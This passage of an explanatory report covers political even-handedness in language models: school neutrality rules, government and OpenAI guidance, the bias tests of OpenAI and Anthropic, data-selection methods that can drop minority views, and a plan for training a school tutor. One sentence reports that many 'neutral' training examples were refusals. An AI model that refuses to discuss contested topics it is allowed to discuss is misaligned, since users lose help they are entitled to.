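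The opposite mistake is to present an open question as settled. For example, a tutor that says "humans are warming the climate, so the country must adopt a carbon tax" is presenting a political choice as a scientific conclusion.

### How schools put this into rules

In 1976 a state agency for civic education brought German specialists from rival political camps together in the town of Beutelsbach. One participant, Hans-Georg Wehling, afterwards wrote down three principles on which they seemed to agree. Nobody voted on them and they aren't a law, but the Beutelsbach Consensus became the standard reference for political education in Germany:

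- Teachers must not overwhelm pupils with desired opinions or stop them from forming their own judgement.
- Teachers must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and in politics.
- Pupils must learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests, and to look for ways to influence it.

The rule on controversy is unclear about whether a topic must be controversial in both scholarship and politics, or in just one of them. This matters for global warming, which politicians dispute but climate scientists don't. Teachers may treat the human role in warming as settled if the rule requires both kinds of controversy, but must treat it as open if either is enough.

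Wehling also suggested that teachers may need to introduce views that are unfamiliar to pupils because of their backgrounds. By contrast, a sycophantic model covers fewer views once the conversation shows what the user believes.

In England, section 406 of the Education Act 1996 requires state-maintained schools to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in teaching. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come up. In 2007 a parent challenged in court the government's plan to send schools Al Gore's climate film, *An Inconvenient Truth*. The judge held that "balanced" in this law means fair and dispassionate, so schools don't have to give every view equal time.

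The Department for Education's 2022 guidance on political impartiality divides questions about climate change much as the epistemic test does. Schools may teach the science as fact and don't need to add unsupported denials for balance. Teachers should give a balanced account of the different views on what governments should do about climate change. In line with the political test, the guidance also treats some principles, such as opposition to racism, as shared values that schools should reinforce.

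Nadhim Zahawi, then education secretary, said the guidance would help children form independent opinions. Mary Bousted, joint leader of the largest teaching union, objected that it would make teachers reluctant to cover controversial topics at all, according to The New Zealand Initiative's *Teaching children to participate in the contest of ideas*. A strict neutrality rule can also make a model reluctant to discuss such topics. Many of the "neutral" training examples that Bhatia and colleagues examined were refusals.

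### What a government and a company ask of models

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two "unbiased AI principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

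The Office of Management and Budget turned these principles into purchasing rules in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. The rules apply to federal contracts, so they don't directly govern what companies sell to schools or the public, though companies may prefer to train one model for everyone. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

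The truth-seeking principle resembles the epistemic test, but the order contains no method for deciding which questions are factual. The order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. A developer still has to decide whether an answer about a topic such as the causes of racial differences in income reports research or promotes an ideology, and the two principles could lead to different decisions.

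OpenAI gives more detailed rules in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of question. If the model is asked whether the earth is flat, it should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. If it is asked whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If it is asked whether slavery should be legal, it should state clearly that slavery is wrong.

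That version therefore used something like all three tests. It also combined two of them in one instruction, which told the model to give each perspective on a topic with several perspectives attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". A popular belief with little evidence behind it would get more space if judged by acceptance than by evidence, and the instruction doesn't specify which should count for more.

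In the 2025 text, OpenAI also treated declining to discuss a polarising topic as a kind of agenda. It said that the model should normally agree to argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion, and that a company building a product on the model may give it a standing viewpoint. In one example, the model answered as an opponent of affirmative action because the developer had instructed it to, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. If the product were a school tutor, pupils and parents would need to know about such an instruction.

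OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising the rules around five values and removing most of the guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Objectivity remains a default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks they want to hear. This allows steerable pluralism while guarding against sycophancy.

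Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. Fine-tuning data can have the same fault. Contrasting the shape of the earth with euthanasia shows a model that two kinds of question exist, but the model also needs examples near the boundary, such as the economic effects of a minimum wage. The rules describe an aim, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

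### Tests of even-handedness in deployed models

OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model grades each answer for five faults:

- expressing political opinions as its own
- covering only one side
- amplifying the user's political emotion
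- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- declining to answer without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That percentage counts all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with politics. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* criticises the company for never defining "bias" and argues that the test mainly measures how the model behaves towards users. An answer could avoid all five faults and still get its facts wrong.

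Anthropic released its own test a month later. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic conceded there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". The test uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay on why the Democrats' healthcare policy is better, and the other for an essay on why the Republicans' is. The set has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains that the pairs also vary in the kind of task. A Claude model then judges whether the two answers show equal depth, engagement and quality.

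In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored about 95%, close to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and xAI's Grok 4 at 96%. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* gives 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. All these models are now several releases old, so the scores are more useful for understanding the method than for choosing a model.

The result depends partly on the judge. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade answers to a sample of 250 prompts, its grades differed most from the original judge's on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

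A model can also score high on even-handedness without presenting several views. Two equally persuasive one-sided essays can get a perfect score as a pair, but a user who asks for one of them never sees the other. Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing perspectives, and found that Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. Paired prompts therefore test steerable pluralism much better than Overton pluralism.

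The pairs also leave out any view that doesn't fit on one of two sides. Religious outlooks, for example, seldom come in left–right pairs. A model that wrote excellent essays for both stricter and looser gun laws could score 100% while covering only two of the six views that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found.

Paired prompts also don't reveal which side a model favours when the user doesn't name one. Triedman and Shmatikov found that models often took firm positions when given no arguments, and a model that does this could still write equally well for both sides on request. Prompts in only one language would miss differences between languages, such as those in the answers about who invented the radio.

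The most serious problem with paired tests arises when the evidence favours one side. Suppose one prompt asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism, and the paired prompt asks for one arguing that they don't. A model gets full marks for arguing both equally well and loses marks for correcting the false claim. Someone still has to decide which questions are contested and remove the settled ones before the test is useful.

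### Plural feedback or the best-supported answer

Who rates a model's answers can influence what the model treats as reasonable. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, draw on the philosophy of science to argue that diverse raters would make models more reliable as well as fairer. People produce knowledge together, and comparing viewpoints exposes assumptions that each group would miss alone. In their example, primatologists had explained social hierarchies among apes and monkeys mainly by what males did, and noticed the active role of females only when more women joined the field.

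They use two ideas from the philosopher Heather Douglas to answer the worry that moral values will spoil objectivity. A position can be objective in the sense that it is balanced across a range of values, possibly with extreme ones left out. A result can also be objective because it comes from open discussion among people with different outlooks.

The argument from open discussion supports ordinary preference training less than it may seem to. Primatologists changed their minds because they had to answer new evidence and criticism. Raters usually compare answers without discussing them, and the reward model combines their choices into one score. González Barman and colleagues see this difficulty and recommend letting raters discuss and revise their judgements. They also suggest having some raters judge from a liberal viewpoint and others from a conservative one, so that the two sides check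 each other. But pooling these ratings into a single score would still remove much of the disagreement.

They concede that accuracy may suffer when raters lack expertise, and propose giving more weight to raters who know the subject. They also want a diverse panel to write the raters' instructions, with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a possible moral limit. This would make the political test a boundary, but the panel would still have to decide which views within it are reasonable.

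The opposing view is that a model should state the best-supported answer. A parent who asks whether a vaccine is safe needs to know what the trials found, and a wider choice of raters adds nothing to those trials. Koehler's experiment suggests that presenting both sides can leave people with a less accurate idea of what experts think. Neutrality can also be a moral failure, for example if a model gave equal respect to the arguments for and against slavery. On this view, a model can still explain what people believe, as long as it doesn't suggest that every belief is equally well supported.

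This case is convincing for factual questions but much weaker for questions such as euthanasia, where a model would have to decide which moral argument is best. Its judgement would come from its training, and the models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues surveyed shared many leanings that nobody has shown to be correct. If every model presented its moral leanings as the best-supported answers, a great many people would hear the same opinions stated as if they were facts.

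Experts are sometimes wrong about facts as well. In 1950 most American geologists rejected the idea that continents move, and a model that gave the best-supported answer would have been wrong too. A poll of the public would not have corrected the mistake. A student would have learned more from an answer that gave the geologists' view, explained that they knew of no force strong enough to move a continent, and mentioned the matching fossils on either side of the Atlantic that were hard to explain if continents stayed still.

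## Methods for selecting examples, worked through for a school tutor

After deciding which questions are contested, a developer has to write or choose the training examples. They can write a small set by hand, keep the examples that score highest for quality, keep examples that differ from one another, or keep those that should most improve the model's score on a chosen test. Researchers mostly designed these methods to make models better at following instructions, so a method can lose viewpoints and still look successful.

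### Examples written to match stated values

Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI showed in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) that only 80 examples can change a model's answers on sensitive subjects. They chose eight categories, such as health, injustice and political opinion, and wrote down the position they wanted GPT-3 to take on each. They then wrote 70 questions on broad subjects and 10 on categories where the model had done badly. A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on the answers.

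They tested the models on 40 new questions, only six of which resembled a training question. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the stated position. The fine-tuned models scored higher than the originals, with the largest gains in the largest models. They also scored higher than models trained on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, so good writing alone doesn't explain the improvement. On 18 tests of general ability, the largest fine-tuned model scored within one percentage point of the original on 12 and within three on the other six.

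The data set contained one position per category, though some positions allowed for several views. For example, its answer to "What makes a person beautiful?" explained that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. The raters checked only whether answers matched OpenAI's positions, so the study doesn't show whether the models could still explain others. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) argues that the values of the engineers, writers and raters all matter in this kind of work. OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) leaves open who should be consulted about the values.

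People can read all of a hand-written set, but they may still miss its effects on other subjects, as the later experiments with 50 to 200 examples showed.

### Quality scores

A pool of 50,000 examples is too large to read closely, so developers often have a model score them. In one case described in *M-DaQ* (2025), ChatGPT scored the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, and researchers kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. A model trained on these followed instructions better than one trained on the full set. *M-DaQ* argues that such methods largely ignore differences between languages and cultures.

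Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, finds no agreed definition of data quality. In most studies it means correctness or cleanness, and in some it includes diversity. A quality scorer can therefore give a view low scores without anyone intending it, for example because the view's supporters use unfamiliar vocabulary.

In this invented example, a pool holds 800 answers that express a majority view and 200 that express a minority view, and teachers consider the two groups equally good. The scorer gives 30% of the majority answers a 5, 40% a 4.5, and the rest lower scores. It gives every minority answer half a point less than an equally good majority answer.

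| | Majority view | Minority view | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Score of 4.5 or more | 560 | 60 | 10% |
| Score of 5 | 240 | 0 | 0% |

A stricter threshold looks like a higher standard, but here it removes the minority view completely.

Real scorers do have political leanings. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) gave reward models 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. All three existing reward models they tested scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. They then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, and these also favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and data set. Left-leaning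 statements scored higher on climate and labour unions, but right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes. Some of the climate statements may contain factual claims, so accuracy could explain part of the gap on that topic.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found a different pattern. On American survey questions, seven reward models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, and prompting did not correct their biases. Two models, UltraRM and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, appear in both studies, so a scorer's apparent leaning depends on the test. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also finds that model judges differ in what they rate highly. A developer should therefore test a scorer on the topics and views in the actual data.

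Filtering can also remove people's real preferences. *WorldPM* (2025) filtered people's votes on Stack Exchange answers by discarding those that a reward model disagreed with. Models trained on the discarded votes learned about as much as models trained on the retained votes, but with the preferences reversed, so the discarded votes were far from random. The paper concludes that they are genuine preferences and that filtering trains a model to match the reward model's preferences. The votes may instead have been consistently poor judgements. On Quora, a noisier site, the same kind of filter improved results on every test.

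*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses the opposite filter. It keeps a minority group's preferences only where they disagree with a general reward model, which leaves a third to a half of the data. This makes training more efficient but risks caricature, as the filter in CultureSPA does.

A simpler remedy is to compare answers only with others that express the same view. In the example above, keeping the best 60% of answers from each view would leave 480 majority answers and 120 minority ones, so minority answers would still make up 20% of the total. *LASER* (2025) does something similar for kinds of task, with separate quality measures for tasks such as coding. Disagreement between raters is a poor reason to discard an example. When two people checked questions about Indonesian culture for *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), their disagreements often reflected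 different perspectives rather than mistakes.

### Diversity of wording and diversity of views

A developer selecting for diversity usually turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, as Tan and colleagues did to compare meanings. The similarity s of two texts is typically between about 0, for unrelated texts, and 1, for identical ones.

A determinantal point process gives every possible subset of the pool a probability, which is higher when its members are less alike. For two examples of equal quality, the probability of choosing both is proportional to 1 − s². Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, combine this with quality. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of a subset Y is

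λ Σ log q_i + (1 − λ) log det(K_Y)

where q_i is the quality of example i, K_Y is the grid of similarities within the subset, and det is its determinant. A higher λ gives more weight to quality. Finding the best subset exactly is impractical, so a program adds one example at a time, always the one that raises the total most. Researchers still build on this approach, for instance in *Reliability-Aware Determinantal Point Processes for Robust Informative Data Selection* (2026).

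Nearest-neighbour coverage is an alternative. It chooses a subset so that every example in the pool has a close neighbour in the subset.

Both methods can wrongly count new wording as a new view. Suppose the subset already contains "Britain was right to declare war in 1914", and the program can add one of two other sentences.

| Candidate | View | Similarity | 1 − s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Britain was not right to declare war in 1914" | Opposite | 0.9 | 0.19 |
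| "In August 1914 London had good reason to fight" | Same | 0.7 | 0.51 |

A determinantal point process is 2.7 times as likely to choose the pair that expresses one view twice. Nearest-neighbour coverage has the same problem, because the opposing sentence is only 0.1 away from the one already chosen and so counts as nearly covered.

The similarities in the table are invented, but 0.9 is realistic. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) reports a similarity of 0.9 between "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real", using a popular embedding model. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

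The usual tests of diversity measures wouldn't reveal this problem. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 diversity measures on 53 data sets of 10,000 examples with the quality of the resulting chat models. Variety of vocabulary predicted quality poorly. The measure the paper proposes, which gives more weight to an example's distance from its closest neighbours, correlated at 0.97 with chat performance. But GPT-4 judged the models on general chat questions, so the result doesn't show that the measure preserves views.

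Developers sometimes measure the diversity of the questions but not of the answers. Aponte, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Fine-Tuning LLMs using Heterogeneous Feedback*, group similar questions and keep the questions in each group whose two answers differ most in toxicity. A data set chosen this way could cover hundreds of subjects from the same outlook. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found a similar gap in book reviews. Models discussed a suitable range of aspects of each book, but GPT-4.1's reviews covered only 36% of the perspectives, or 50% when it adopted personas, compared with 98% for human reviews.

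*More Is Not More* (2026) reduces the influence of format by having a model extract the separate opinions from each text before comparing them. This removes polite filler, but embeddings can still place a statement close to its negation. The Twitter study retrained its embedding model on sentences from users whose stance was known. For a small data set, it is safer to have people label the view in each answer and to use embeddings only to find near-duplicates among answers that express the same view.

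### Influence on a target test

Influence methods start from a target set, a few dozen or a few hundred examples of what the model should do well. They estimate how much training on each candidate would help. If g_d is the gradient for a candidate (the direction in which the model's numbers would have to change to raise its error on that example fastest), g_v is the gradient for a target example, and η is the size of the training step, then

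change in error on the target ≈ −η (g_d · g_v)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that reduces the error on the candidate also reduces it on the target.

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared one such method, LESS, with several others. They chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 for each of seven tests. The average score was 44.2 with LESS and 42.2 with a random choice balanced across sources. A method that compares the model's internal representations of the candidates and targets reached 46.4 and used less compute than LESS. With a pool of 5.8 million, this method reached 50.5, while several others did worse than random choice and LESS needed too much compute to run.

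*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) estimates a candidate example's influence by putting the example in the prompt and measuring how much easier other tasks become. Training on 10% of the data, chosen this way, matched or beat training on all of it.

When candidate answers express different viewpoints, the selection depends on the target set. Suppose an answer for view A raises the score on each A target by 1 and lowers it on each B target by 1, and an answer for B does the reverse. With eight A targets and two B targets, A answers have an average influence of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 and B answers have −0.6. A program that ranks candidates by average influence will choose only A answers.

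Ivison and colleagues avoid averaging by taking the best remaining candidate for each target in turn. In the example, this would give B a fifth of the choices, or half if the numbers of targets were equal. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) describes a sampling method that selects more data for tasks with low influence scores, which might also help neglected views. But these studies tested skills such as mathematics and coding, and whether the trained models are pluralistic remains untested.

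### An illustration: 2,000 examples for a school tutor

The following plan for a secondary-school tutor in history and science is an illustration that draws on the experiments in earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and its quotas and thresholds are judgements.

The team first checks any existing data it wants to reuse. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the open data behind OLMo 3. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pre-training set and by 6.3 to 1 in the SFT set. Only 2.6% of the SFT examples had a leaning, so misclassifying a few neutral ones could change the 6.3 to 1 ratio. Across eight policy issues, the data's stances correlated at 0.88 with the models' stances. This doesn't prove that the data caused the models' stances, but it is a good reason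 to check a pool before sampling from it.

Two subject teachers then divide each question into parts and independently label each part settled or contested. They judge factual parts by the evidence and treat moral parts as contested unless public values such as equal citizenship settle them. They label a question mixed if it has both settled and contested parts. If the teachers disagree, a third decides and records the reason.

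| Kind of question | Example | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | How do scientists know the age of the earth? | 700 |
| Mixed | How should a country reduce its carbon emissions? | 600 (60 questions, 10 each) |
| Contested | Was Britain right to declare war in 1914? | 400 (50 questions, 8 each) |
| No dispute involved | Can you check my essay plan? | 300 |

In 100 of the settled examples, a student asks about a belief that the evidence contradicts, for example why some people think the earth is 6,000 years old. The tutor explains the belief, attributes it to those who hold it, and states what the evidence shows.

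For every mixed or contested question, the team lists about four views. Zheng and colleagues found that choosing values relevant to a question worked better than choosing the same number at random, so a longer list isn't necessarily better. Each view gets a record with these entries:

- the view in one sentence, with its main reasons
- a text by someone who holds it, and evidence that others do too
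- the strongest objection, and how a supporter would reply
- the names of two reviewers who hold the view, and of a teacher who checked the facts

Reviewers have to agree to the use of their names. If a view's supporters disagree among themselves, the record includes that disagreement.

Each contested question gets eight examples. Two present all the views, in different orders. Four explain one view each, which the pupil names in the question. The last two are conversations in which the pupil objects to a view and the tutor explains how a supporter would reply. Mixed questions get the same eight, plus two about the facts alone.

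Each view gets the same number of examples because the tutor should explain every view well, however many people hold it. If a pupil needs to know how common a view is, the answer can include a survey figure with its date.

An overview of the 1914 question could contain these parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Facts | Germany invaded Belgium on 4 August 1914. Britain had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in a treaty of 1839, and it declared war that night. |
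| Treaty view | Some people argue that Britain had to keep its promise, because small countries rely on such treaties. |
| Balance-of-power view | Some argue that a victorious Germany would have dominated Europe and threatened Britain. |
| Neutrality view | Some argue that Britain could have stayed out, and that joining made the war longer and more costly. |
| Pacifist view | Some, including many Quakers, argue that killing on this scale was wrong whatever Germany had done. |
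| Why they disagree | They differ on how far a treaty binds a country, what Germany would have done next, and whether war can be right. |

The facts stay the same in all eight examples, even when the pupil asks about only one view. Each view gets a similar number of words and reasons and the same reporting verb, since pupils who read "supporters claim" beside "critics show" would infer that they should believe the critics. Two readers from opposite sides check the tone. The team also trains a simple classifier to predict which side an answer takes from features such as length, hedging and words of praise. If it does much better than chance, the writers revise the answers.

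Teachers write some of the drafts, and a model writes others from the records after the team has tested it for leanings of its own. Reviewers first reject the inaccurate drafts from a pool of perhaps 4,000. Within each view and type of example, the team then removes near-duplicates and ranks the remaining drafts by quality. The team trains the tutor with SFT because later preference training can amplify an imbalance and make it harder to correct.

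| Decision | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Balancing opinions during SFT | Experiments with survey answers, on small models |
| Matching style and length across views | Experiments in which models learned style more easily than content |
| Naming the perspective in the question | Judgement, with indirect support from experiments on insecure code and teaching instructions |
| Including many settled questions | Judgement, as a precaution against false balance |
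| Having supporters review each view | Judgement, supported by the weak performance of automatic judges at predicting people's reactions |
| The labels, the list of views and equal quotas | Judgement |
| Using 2,000 examples | Judgement; far fewer can shift a model's opinions, but no experiment shows how many it needs to learn this range |

### Checks before release

Solaiman and Dennison used one set of questions to find weaknesses and another to measure the final result. The tutor's team should do the same, because a model can do well on questions the team used to improve it and still do badly on others. Every check below uses new questions, and the team releases the model only if it passes all five.

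| Check | Test | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and validity | 40 mixed or contested questions on topics outside the training data, with 160 listed views | Answers cover at least 128 views, and people really hold at least 95% of the views presented | Either figure is lower |
| Subject accuracy | 2,000 exam questions, and 100 settled questions that many people dispute | At most one point below the original model on the exam, and no false balance | A larger drop, or any false balance |
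| Unrelated topics | Ten subjects outside the course, in several wordings, before and after training | No subject's average stance moves by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Any subject moves further, in either direction |
| Results by group | At least 50 people from each main religious, political and ethnic group rate both models on how fairly they represent their views | No group's average falls by more than 0.3 on a five-point scale | Any group's average falls further |
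| Prompting alone | The original model with a good prompt, the course documents and the records of views | The fine-tuned model covers at least 16 more of the 160 views | It covers fewer than 16 more |

A view counts as covered if two reviewers who hold it agree that the answer states it correctly and gives its main reason. This test is easier to pass than the one used by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, so a target of 80% is more realistic than the low scores in their study suggest. With 160 views, chance alone could move the result by about six percentage points either way.

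The test for false balance allows no failures, but passing it doesn't prove the problem is gone. A tutor that gave false balance on 3% of such questions would still pass a 100-question test about one time in twenty.

On unrelated topics, the tutor's answers may shift by at most a quarter of the average shift that Graham and colleagues found after training on slanted economics. The limit applies in both directions because nobody asked for the tutor's views on other subjects to change. People should read a sample of these answers, and a school that teaches in several languages should repeat the check in each language.

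The group check is meant to find losses that an overall average can hide, as it did in the Bielik experiment. If the difference between each person's ratings of the two models has a standard deviation of about one point, a group of 50 people is enough to detect a fall of roughly 0.3 points. A smaller group needs more people, or its result will be mostly noise.

### When not to fine-tune

If the prompted model does about as well as the fine-tuned one and passes the checks for accuracy, coverage and fairness to groups, the team should use the prompt. Prompting matched fine-tuning in Xu and colleagues' work on 18 countries, and a prompt is much easier to inspect and correct than a fine-tuned model.

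Fine-tuning is also the wrong way to supply missing facts, as Becker and colleagues argue, or facts that change. A lesson on current climate policy needs documents that a teacher can replace when the law changes. In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang and colleagues say that developers with little data from the people they want to represent can either retrieve a few relevant examples for each prompt or use no examples and condition the model when it answers.

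A team that can't find anyone to review a community's view shouldn't train a tutor to speak for that community. The tutor can instead quote a published source and name its author. A team without the time or money for the release checks shouldn't fine-tune either, because training could change answers the team will never examine.

Fine-tuning is most useful for teaching a habit that prompts don't produce reliably. In Seo and colleagues' ethics discussions, the prompted AI participants tended to accept whatever students said. If a tutor still abandons a view at the first objection after several prompt revisions, fine-tuning it on the conversations in the training set is worth trying.
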